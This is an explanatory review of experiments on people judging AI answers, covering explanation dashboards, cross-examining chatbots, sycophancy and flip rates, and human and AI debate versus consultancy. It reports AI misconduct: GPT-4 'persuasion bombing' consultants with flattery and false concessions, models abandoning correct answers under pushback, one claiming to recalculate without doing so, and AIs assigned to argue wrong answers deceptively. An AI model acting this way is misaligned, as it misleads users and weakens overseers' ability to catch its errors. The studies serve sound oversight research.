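One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts had mattered most and what the AI would have predicted if one of them had been different. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing questions from a menu. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that steered them towards the facts they had relied on in their own decision. The fifth could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot, which generated its own wording to explain the results.

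The two middle rows of the table cover cases in which the person and the AI had initially disagreed.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Steering chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
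| Average time spent (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct decision. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent the longest on the task but kept only 11% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. This was significantly lower than with the dashboard, but not significantly lower than with the other two chatbots. The menu chatbot was the only one that significantly increased switching when the AI was right, compared with seeing the prediction alone. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and the differences in final accuracy could be due to chance.

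He and colleagues also measured how well participants understood the AI. They asked participants which three facts had mattered most to their own decision and compared these with the facts that had mattered most to the AI. By this measure, users of the GPT-4 chatbot understood the AI significantly less well than users of the dashboard or the other chatbots. They had called up the explanation that ranks the facts by importance more often than the other chatbot users had, so lack of access to it doesn't explain the difference. But the measure is imperfect, because someone can know what mattered to an AI and sensibly base their own decision on something else.

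People's own ratings didn't reveal this difference, since they felt they understood about as much with the dashboard as with the chatbots. Explanations made the AI seem more understandable and predictable than seeing its prediction alone, but they had no clear effect on general trust in it or on how reliable people thought it was. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant.

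Across all the groups, people who felt they understood the AI better, or trusted it more, were more likely to give up correct decisions. He and colleagues suspect this reflects the illusion of explanatory depth, although they didn't test for it directly.

The figures on over-reliance call for some caution because the AI made only three mistakes, so each person had at most three chances to keep a correct decision when the AI disagreed. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after planning the rest of the experiment, and recruited its participants separately.

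*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found that conversation neither helped nor hurt. In the experiment, 42 people predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. They saw the predictions of a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, so that it made errors such as sometimes predicting more rentals in strong wind. Everyone also saw charts of how each factor affected the prediction. To help interpret the charts, half had an AI chat assistant and half had a fixed list of questions and answers.

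Participants practised on 16 cases and saw the true number after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without assistance and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (bicycles) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Questions on how the model worked | 50% right | 47% right | 20% (guessing) |
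| Questions on where it went wrong | 34% right | 31% right | 17% (guessing) |

The chat assistant came out slightly ahead on both sets of questions and slightly behind on the predictions, but none of these differences was close to statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this. But with only 42 people, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit, and participants made little use of the help available.

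Both groups beat the model, unlike participants in the loan experiment and in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. But the conditions were favourable, because participants knew that the model was flawed, they knew that few people cycle in a gale, and they saw the model's mistakes during practice. Overseers of an AI that knows more than they do would lack the last two advantages.

Other research favours conversation, but for different purposes. Kruschel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people answered questions about a model's behaviour faster, and understood the model better, when they could chat about it than when they used a static display. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) found that a chatbot helped people turn a prediction of their heart disease risk into practical steps for reducing it. Among the 34 participants, those who had used chatbots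 before benefited more. Neither finding shows that conversation helps people notice when a prediction is wrong.

### What successful questioners did

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment kept notes on what worked. They learned to trust the AI on simple facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several found it useful to ask about facts and definitions before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't affect how they read everything else. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between. The AI tended not to contradict itself within a conversation, so resetting was a better test of whether it would give the same answer again.

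One exam question asked what kind of legal provision requires anyone who subdivides a piece of land to build only houses, on lots of at least two acres. The participant had the AI define three kinds of covenant and asked which of them fit. Then they reset the conversation and gave the AI the whole question with all four options. The AI correctly answered "negative covenant" both times.

With the stories, the most reliable method was to ask the AI for a quotation and then search the text for it. This checks the AI's claim against the story itself, which cross-examination alone cannot do.

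Asking for facts first also seemed to help in an experiment with a chatbot set up to mislead people. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave 77 people three tasks. One was to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking and defend it with convincing but false reasons. One participant who relied on it very little asked about conditions on the moon and the uses of each item, then worked out a ranking independently. Another, who relied on it heavily, asked for the ranking, discussed a few doubtful points with it, and submitted the chatbot's list.

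Liu and colleagues compared records of people's clicks, typing and scrolling with how far they accepted the false information. In one pattern, based on only nine people, participants hesitated for a long time before writing to the chatbot and asked follow-up questions, but accepted its answers in the end. Apparently they sensed a problem, but the chatbot's replies reassured them. These are correlations, so it may be that careful people both ask better questions and accept fewer errors.

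The AI might also ask the questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which is mainly about AIs that ask what a user wants before answering, cites research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims.

Recchia and colleagues taught all their participants the right techniques, but the participants still did worse than the AI alone. The best result in that experiment came when GPT-3.5 imitated one participant who had held especially long conversations with it, which raised its accuracy on new questions from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think this worked because the long exchanges gave the AI room to reconsider, much as step-by-step reasoning does. If so, they improved the AI's answers without making a person better at judging them.

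A more basic weakness of looking for contradictions is that it can miss errors the AI makes consistently. It catches an AI that is guessing, because a guess may change after a reset, but an AI that has learned something false will repeat it every time, and one that is trying to deceive will try to keep its answers consistent. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a participant asked about a well-known 1939 experiment on leadership styles. The AI first praised the effects of democratic leadership. After a reset, it confidently stated that the democratic group had also been the most productive, which was wrong but consistent with its earlier answer.

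A contradiction can also be misleading. The AI in that experiment usually yielded when participants corrected it, and sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings. If a leading question makes an AI change its answer, its first answer may still have been right.

The value of a consistent answer therefore depends on how often the AI would be consistent when wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right 75% of the time, and that careful questioning draws a contradiction out of it in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. If no contradiction appears, the chance that its answer is right is

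$$\frac{0.75\times0.8}{0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.4}\approx 86\%.$$

Suppose a later model is no more accurate but contradicts itself only 10% of the time when it is wrong and 5% when it is right. A consistent answer from this model is right 76% of the time, so the judge gains almost no information by questioning it. A judge who learned from the earlier model how much to trust a consistent answer would still be 86% confident.

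## Studies of people who dispute an AI's answer

When a judge tells an AI that its answer is wrong, the AI can defend the answer, give way, or set out the points on which they disagree. The AI's reaction helps the judge only if it depends on whether the objection is right. An AI that defends every answer reacts the same way to good and bad objections, and so does one that always gives way. The judge may still learn new facts while arguing with either of these AIs, but learns nothing from whether it gives way.

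### When the AI defends its answer

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and others studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that 244 consultants took part. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output by asking it to clarify or justify its suggestions. The researchers logged every exchange.

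When consultants first challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it defended the recommendation with more statistics and other information. When they pushed further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of tactics, including claims about its own credibility, further logical arguments and attempts at rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

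Some of these replies would have been easy to mistake for concessions. GPT-4's responses to consultants included "You are correct in your assessment" and apologies for errors that were then described as minor. A judge has to check whether the recommendation changed to find out whether an objection had any effect.

A field study like this shows what professionals do when they have a realistic task and choose their own words, which a scripted experiment can't. But it can't show that GPT-4's persistence changed anyone's decision, because the consultants chose whether to challenge GPT-4 and how hard. Those who pushed hardest may have been the most sceptical or received the worst answers, and either would affect how often they ended up right. Measuring the effect of GPT-4's persuasion would require a comparison group that raised the same objections with an AI that replied neutrally. Randazzo's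 explanation, that people accept the output because the AI has persuaded them or worn them down, is plausible, but chat logs alone can't establish it.

Downes (2026), a commentator on learning and technology, points out that the study used a model from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. He writes that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor's judgement. If there was no correct answer, GPT-4's persistence wasn't necessarily a failure. Stackpole, however, writes that GPT-4 defended its output even when it was incorrect.

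Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and having separate AIs criticize the output. Outside checking isn't a complete remedy, because online research made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident, on average, even in the AI's wrong answers.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured the effect of a determined persuader. In their first experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events, with two possible answers to each question. A control group worked alone, while the others had a live chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another participant who could earn money by persuading them.

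For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so the study is a consultancy. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The most accurate quiz takers earned a £10 bonus.

| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the persuader argued for the right answer | no persuader | 78% | 82% |
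| Right when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | no persuader | 62% | 55% |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Average confidence | 67% | 75% | 79% |

The average accuracy for the two groups with persuaders is the midpoint of the two rows above it. The persuaders barely changed average accuracy, because the gains when they argued for the right answer offset the losses when they argued for the wrong one. But people who talked to Claude were 12 points more confident than people who worked alone. On average, people working alone were slightly underconfident, while those talking to Claude were overconfident by about 10 points.

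The size of that gap is approximate, because someone guessing between two answers might report a confidence of 0 instead of 50. This matters less when comparing the groups, because they all used the same scale. Despite the gap, more confident answers were more likely to be right. The experiment found no meaningful difference in how well confidence predicted accuracy between people who talked to Claude and people who talked to a human.

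How far the gains and losses cancel out depends partly on the choice of questions. After removing 12 questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own, Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that Claude raised accuracy by 15 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 11 when it argued for the wrong one, an average gain of about two points. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3 as the persuader, accuracy rose by 8 points in the first case and fell by 17.5 in the second, an average loss of almost five.

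As the quiz went on, people followed Claude's false arguments less often, but followed its true ones as often as before. On the first question, people chose their persuader's answer about 13 percentage points more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human. This gap shrank by about one point with each question. People who had already resisted a false argument were also less likely to follow Claude later.

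An overseer needs this kind of selective scepticism, but the participants may have developed it because they knew enough to catch some of Claude's false arguments. They answered 70% of the questions correctly without help. An overseer who knows nothing about the subject might never catch even one of the AI's mistakes.

Claude's style may explain some of its influence. Its messages averaged 29 words, compared with 13 for the human persuaders, and it hedged less. In an exploratory analysis, words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" statistically accounted for part of its advantage. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers have more confidence in answers that sound sure.

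The experiment compares having a persuader with having none, so it doesn't show whether people who argued back did better than people who mostly listened.

### When the AI gives way

Unlike GPT-4 in the BCG study, the AI in Bowman and colleagues' experiment usually yielded when participants corrected it. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users "sycophancy" and often measure it by the flip rate, the share of answers that an AI changes after a challenge.

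In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether an argument alone could make an AI abandon a right answer, without a user expressing displeasure. They had each of seven models write arguments for the wrong options on multiple-choice exam questions. In a new session, the model answered a question. If it was right, it then saw one of the arguments for a wrong option and answered again.

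GPT-5.1 abandoned its right answer 23% of the time. Across models, the rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B, the most stable, to 97% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The average rate also varied by subject, from 21% to 81%. When told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, all the models flipped more often, by seven points on average. Longer arguments made two of the models flip significantly more often but had little effect on the rest.

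A user who finds a good argument elsewhere could do more harm. When Nikeghbal and colleagues chose the most effective argument for each question from those written by all the models, flip rates were up to 24 points higher than with the model's own arguments. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these rates may overstate how often a model changes its answer with reasoning on.

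The test also counts only right answers that become wrong. An AI that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though users could never correct its mistakes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured changes in both directions. Under pushback, the two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time. When they started out wrong, they switched to the right answer only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

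Suppose an AI that behaves like the first of these is right on 75% of questions, and a user disputes every answer. Its accuracy after the dispute will be at most

$$0.75\times(1-0.42)+0.25\times0.125\approx 0.47.$$

A user who disputes only suspicious answers will do less harm, provided those answers really are wrong more often than the rest.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) examined much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed the same short conversation many times, with and without one line of pushback. The version without pushback is a necessary control, since a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer this way up to 26% of the time on the longer arithmetic problems.

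In these problems, six models had to follow two counters through a series of steps and decide whether one of them had passed a threshold. In some conversations the user said the opposite answer was right, and in others the user challenged the model's answer without proposing another.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to pushback by correcting itself. It gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently and by 65 when the user expressed mild doubt. Without pushback, only 15% of its replies included written calculations. With most of the polite wordings of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and at least 85% of those reached the right answer.

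Haiku 4.5 mostly deferred to the user. When the user stated the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. When its reply included no calculations, it switched to the user's answer 98% of the time. In one conversation, it reached the right answer after working through 54 steps. When the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculations, and gave a new, wrong value.

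A concession can therefore mean something quite different depending on which model makes it. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an AI is right 75% of the time and the user disputes every answer.

| How often the AI gives way when it is wrong | How often it gives way when it is right | Chance that an answer it gives up was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 25% |
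| 40% | 60% | 18% |

The AI in the middle row concedes at random, so its concession gives the user no new information about whether the original answer was right. When the AI in the bottom row concedes, the user has slightly more reason than before to think the original answer was right. The overall flip rates, which are 22.5%, 60% and 55% from top to bottom, don't show this difference.

When an AI changes its answer to an arithmetic problem, a judge can look for new working before trusting the change. But working can also make an AI less likely to give up a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a detailed calculation containing one planted error, presented as its own earlier answer. When challenged, it gave up this answer less often than when its earlier reply had stated only the wrong result, by 29 percentage points with one wording and 41 with another. It still corrected the faulty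 calculation in 57% and 38% of replies, respectively, and abandoned a correct one in only 6% and 4%. The benefit of a correct calculation was less clear on a new set of problems.

How a model responds also depends on how the user objects. On 240 short moral cases, the models that changed their answers most in response to a stated opinion weren't generally those that changed them most when challenged. GPT-5-mini's answers shifted by 38 points when the user stated an opposing view and by 5 when the user expressed a mild doubt. Haiku 4.5's answers shifted by 13 points after an opposing view and by 22 after a mild doubt. Opus 5's answers didn't measurably change in either case.

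Behaviour on one task also doesn't predict behaviour on another. GPT-5-mini was the model most easily swayed by opinions on the moral cases, yet opinions hardly affected its arithmetic. On the moral cases, pushback had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers were nearly evenly split than when they all agreed. A judge's objection therefore influences the model most when its answer is least certain, which is also when the judge most needs independent advice.

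Under pressure, models tended to shift towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions, whether they were asked "was the action wrong?" or "was the action acceptable?". Since "no" means opposite things in the two cases, a judge who asks only one of these questions may mistake a tendency to say "no" for a change of view.

### What agreement does to people

Even a careful judge can become overconfident if they misunderstand why an AI conceded. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that their objection is right. If the AI concedes to every objection, the judge should still be 60% sure afterwards. But a judge who wrongly thinks the AI concedes three times as often to good objections as to bad ones will now be 82% sure, even though they are no more likely to be right than before.

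Experiments have found that agreeable chatbots can strengthen people's convictions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme.

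However, "overconfidence" in the title covers people's tendency to see themselves as better than average, which sycophantic chatbots increased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. This is different from being too sure that a particular answer is right. Political opinions on topics such as gun control also have no agreed right answer, so a stronger opinion isn't necessarily less accurate.

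Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

The paper's 2025 version describes an experiment in which participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers set up the AI either to be sycophantic, endorsing people's actions about as often as commercial models do, or to be less agreeable. People who talked to the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they had been in the right. The experiment can show that agreement increases conviction, but it can't measure accuracy because there is no verified answer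 to who was to blame in an argument between friends.

In another study that Tech Policy Press summarizes, participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and more trustworthy. Developers who train a model on such ratings may teach it to give way more often, even when doing so doesn't make users more accurate. A company that relied on user complaints to find errors would probably miss cases where the model wrongly gave way, because users have no reason to complain when their mistaken objections succeed.

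### When the AI sets out the disagreement

Another approach is for the AI to help the person find exactly where they disagree. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested an assistant called Deliberative AI on graduate admissions decisions. The person and the AI each give their view. The assistant then identifies the differences, the two discuss them, and either can change position.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), which proposes an assistant that builds on the user's own reasoning, notes that in Deliberative AI the person and the AI discuss individual features of a case. Suppose the person wants to reject an applicant for poor grades and the AI recommends accepting them for their research experience. The person and the AI can discuss how much grades and research experience should count, instead of repeating "reject" and "accept". This makes it easier for the person to see which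 of the AI's claims they can judge.

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* calls its study exploratory and reports only that the method could make decisions more accurate and reliance on the AI more appropriate. The format has clear advantages over an ordinary dispute because people state their own view and can compare it with the AI's, much as participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment could when they had to answer first. But the assistant can also revise its suggestion during the discussion, so a sycophantic model could reach agreement by giving way. A person who had talked the AI out of good advice might still feel that the deliberation had gone well.

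A devil's advocate avoids this problem by opposing whatever people favour. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* describes earlier work in which a language model argued against either an AI's recommendation or the majority view in a group. Because the model was assigned to disagree, its opposition is not evidence that the group is wrong. Any benefit has to come from the facts it raises or from making people reconsider their reasons.

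In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of group hiring decisions, researchers tried to get that benefit without letting the AI mislead people. They instructed the AI to identify the group's favourite candidate, choose a rival and give strong reasons for preferring the rival, in at most 75 words. The AI may not invent facts about the candidates or claim that some qualities matter more than others. The second rule leaves the group to weigh the evidence, but the AI can still choose facts selectively, as a devil's advocate is supposed to do.

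In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate joined groups of junior and senior members. One junior member said the AI made them feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." This could matter for oversight if the person who notices an AI's mistake is also the least able to contradict the group. But participants described the AI's influence on the final decisions as subtle, and the remark is about how disagreeing felt, not whether the group decided correctly.

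Another junior member thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to decide without the AI and save energy. The researchers hypothesize that a moderate amount of opposition might improve both decisions and satisfaction, while too much would overload people and make them stop using the tool. To test this, researchers would need to vary how often the AI objects, on questions with known answers, and record both the errors the group catches and the right decisions it abandons.

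## Debates over a text the judge cannot see

Someone who disputes an AI's answer has to come up with the objections. In a debate, a second expert who knows as much as the first raises them. To test whether this helps, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. Most early experiments created such questions by hiding a text from the judge.

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts in these experiments are mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Two debaters read the story and argue for different answers, the right one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. The judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote. In the later experiments, software marks each quotation that matches the story word for word, so the judge can tell if a debater has invented one. Debaters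 can still misrepresent what a passage means or leave out the passage that matters.

Fiction works well for these debates because judges can't answer the questions from general knowledge alone. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

### Arguments that added nothing to the evidence

The first experiments only partly hid the story from judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates with just one argument for each answer. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories, wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, and picked one to three short passages as support. Each time a judge chose the answer they had argued for, they earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder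 to defend.

The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story, enough time to search for a phrase but not to read the whole text. On some questions they had only the story, and on others they also had the writers' chosen passages, either alone or with the arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the passages, and 72% with the passages and the arguments. On the remaining questions, judges also did best with the passages and no arguments.

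Judges seem to have been swayed by the amount of text supporting an answer. When they could read the arguments, each extra passage supporting an answer made them about four percentage points more likely to choose it, and every ten extra words of argument added about one point. Arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length, so length didn't help judges identify the right answer. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. Ignoring them made no clear difference to accuracy.

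The arguments may have failed because nobody rebutted them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by having other writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The judges were 16 freelancers, the better half of a group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement, during which they could read the story, and answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant "abstain".

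At first, the payments made answering a better choice than abstaining if the judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75%. The table shows judges' decisions after the second round.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth answering at 60%: passages only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Worth answering at 60%: with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
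| Worth answering at 75%: passages only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Worth answering at 75%: with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments and rebuttals made no statistically significant difference under either payment scheme. Under the first scheme, judges who read them were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right, but these differences could also be due to chance. Only the payments clearly affected how confident judges were. Several judges had said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side.

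In a sample the researchers read, at least 85% of the writers' rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument. But some questions were about matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where both answers could be defensible.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge and let the judge decide when to end the session. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. They completed 413 sessions, with either other participants or GPT-4 as the experts.

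The judge began by reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge could then comment or ask questions, and the debaters replied in turn. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation, so the two debaters could quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see.

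The judges' logarithmic score included a penalty of 0.05 for each extra round, to discourage them from prolonging the debate until the debaters had quoted most of the story. But the penalty is small. Before it is applied, a calibrated judge can expect to score −0.47 when 90% sure and −0.40 when 92% sure, so an extra round that adds even those two percentage points of certainty raises the expected score by more than the penalty.

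| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten points more accurate in debates than in consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. They had also added the consultancies and the AI sessions several months into the study, by which time some participants had changed and others had more practice. Accuracy varied a lot between judges, and the best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them.

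In every format except human debate, judges averaged below −1, the score for an immediate 50–50 verdict. Most of the shortfall comes from the penalty for extra rounds, but even without it those three formats would average only about −1. Judges who are right about 80% of the time can still score this badly if they are too confident when they are wrong. Ignoring the penalty, a judge with 80% accuracy averages −0.72 by always reporting 80% confidence, but −1.34 by always reporting 99%.

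In all four formats, judges were overconfident when they gave an answer a probability above 90%. In human debates, judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. At lower confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The calibration errors in the table may slightly exaggerate the advantage of human debate, because human debate had the most sessions and chance variation inflates this measure more in small samples.

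Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, even though the judge knew that half of all consultants were defending a wrong answer. In feedback sessions, participants said that if a judge asked for evidence supporting the other answer, a dishonest consultant could just say there was none. Asking for evidence against the other answer made this harder. Participants also warned judges not to trust consultants merely because they were responsive.

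GPT-4 was a much worse liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that once judges caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, they knew its answer was wrong, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove their doubts. If so, the good result for AI consultancy depended on GPT-4 lying badly and would disappear with a better liar.

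The researchers also examined the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in each of the human formats. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had not made good use of the available evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Many mistakes had more than one cause.

A third of the mistakes in debates happened because judges stopped too early. In 25% of the mistakes, judges stopped after a single round, and in another 8% they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds, before anyone could respond to what had persuaded them. They had little reason to be confident in an argument before hearing a reply to it. Since the penalty for continuing was so small, Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped to save the effort of another round. They suggest requiring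 one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

### Debates between AIs

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were no more accurate with GPT-4's debates than with its consultancies. Khan and colleagues got a better result with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and a second copy that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one.

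The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with the other judges and explained their decisions. The 21 judges spent an hour or two on a calibration exercise. In the main test, they made 953 judgements on 47 questions without learning whether they were right. They read finished transcripts in the static versions and took part in the interactive versions.

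Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions, though the difference was barely significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Being able to take part in a debate did not make judges more accurate. This surprised the researchers, since judges could have asked about whatever they were most unsure of. The benefit of debate seems to have come from watching two AIs argue rather than from arguing with them.

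Judges had better Brier scores in debates than in consultancies, and they were underconfident in debates. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of static debates, and they were right in 94% of those. This implies that they were right in about 77% of the rest, although they had reported only 55% to 70% confidence. They therefore had a good sense of which verdicts were less reliable, but they underestimated how often those verdicts were right. An overseer could send the less confident verdicts, about a third of the total, to an expert.

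This seems to conflict with the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Khan and colleagues capped judges' confidence at 95%, so nobody could make the 99% claims that do the most damage when wrong. The calibration exercise may have helped too.

Combining the verdicts of six human judges per question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to as much as 98%. Each judge had seen a separately generated debate on the question, so the vote also averaged out the debaters' mistakes, and a jury watching a single debate might gain less.

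Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making the AIs more persuasive, meaning that they win more often whichever side they argue. They compared 20 versions of the debaters, using AI judges. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. The researchers think this is because developers had trained the models to be honest, which made them poor at defending falsehoods, so picking the most persuasive of many attempts helped dishonest consultants the most.

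There is less evidence about human judges. They were less accurate after debates between two weaker AIs, versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. The weaker AIs also deceived people less when acting as consultants. But the experiments used different questions, some of which may have been harder. The stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations, so they were persuasive partly because they were better at finding evidence.

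### Why the results differ

Michael and colleagues list several reasons why debate might have helped their judges but not those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to expect another reply. Judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debaters because they couldn't look anything up in the story.

Khan and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first two reasons. Their debates always lasted three rounds, and judges reached 88% accuracy without asking any questions. In a separate test, AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Feedback doesn't explain the difference either, because Parrish and colleagues gave their judges feedback after each question, while Khan and colleagues gave theirs none during the main test.

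Hiding the story probably mattered more, since a judge who can search the text has less need for arguments. The studies also compared debate with different alternatives. The 2022 experiments used passages chosen by both sides, while the later studies used a consultant, who could leave out important passages when defending a wrong answer. The results are compatible because evidence from both sides can be much better than evidence from one side, even if arguments add little once the judge has both sides' evidence.

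Michael and colleagues may have found no benefit from AI debates because their AI debaters were not skilled enough. Their GPT-4 debaters quoted less than half as much as the human ones, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues told their AIs that repeating quotations gave no advantage, and gave them separate advice for each round, such as attacking the opponent's argument in the second. Michael and colleagues could also have missed a real benefit because they had only 163 AI sessions, which left a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction on the difference between AI debate and AI consultancy.

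### Is it the evidence or the argument?

Anything that reveals more of a story will help a judge who knows nothing about it. Debate might therefore look useful in these experiments because it gives judges quotations, even if they learn nothing from the arguments.

Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge that saw only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. It was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. They didn't repeat this test with people, but in a survey of 16 of their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. These results fit the 2022 experiments, where passages helped people but arguments didn't. They also match what Jain and colleagues found when they gave fact-checkers quotations without the AI's verdict.

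The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, however. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after debates. The second debater added the passages that a dishonest consultant would have left out.

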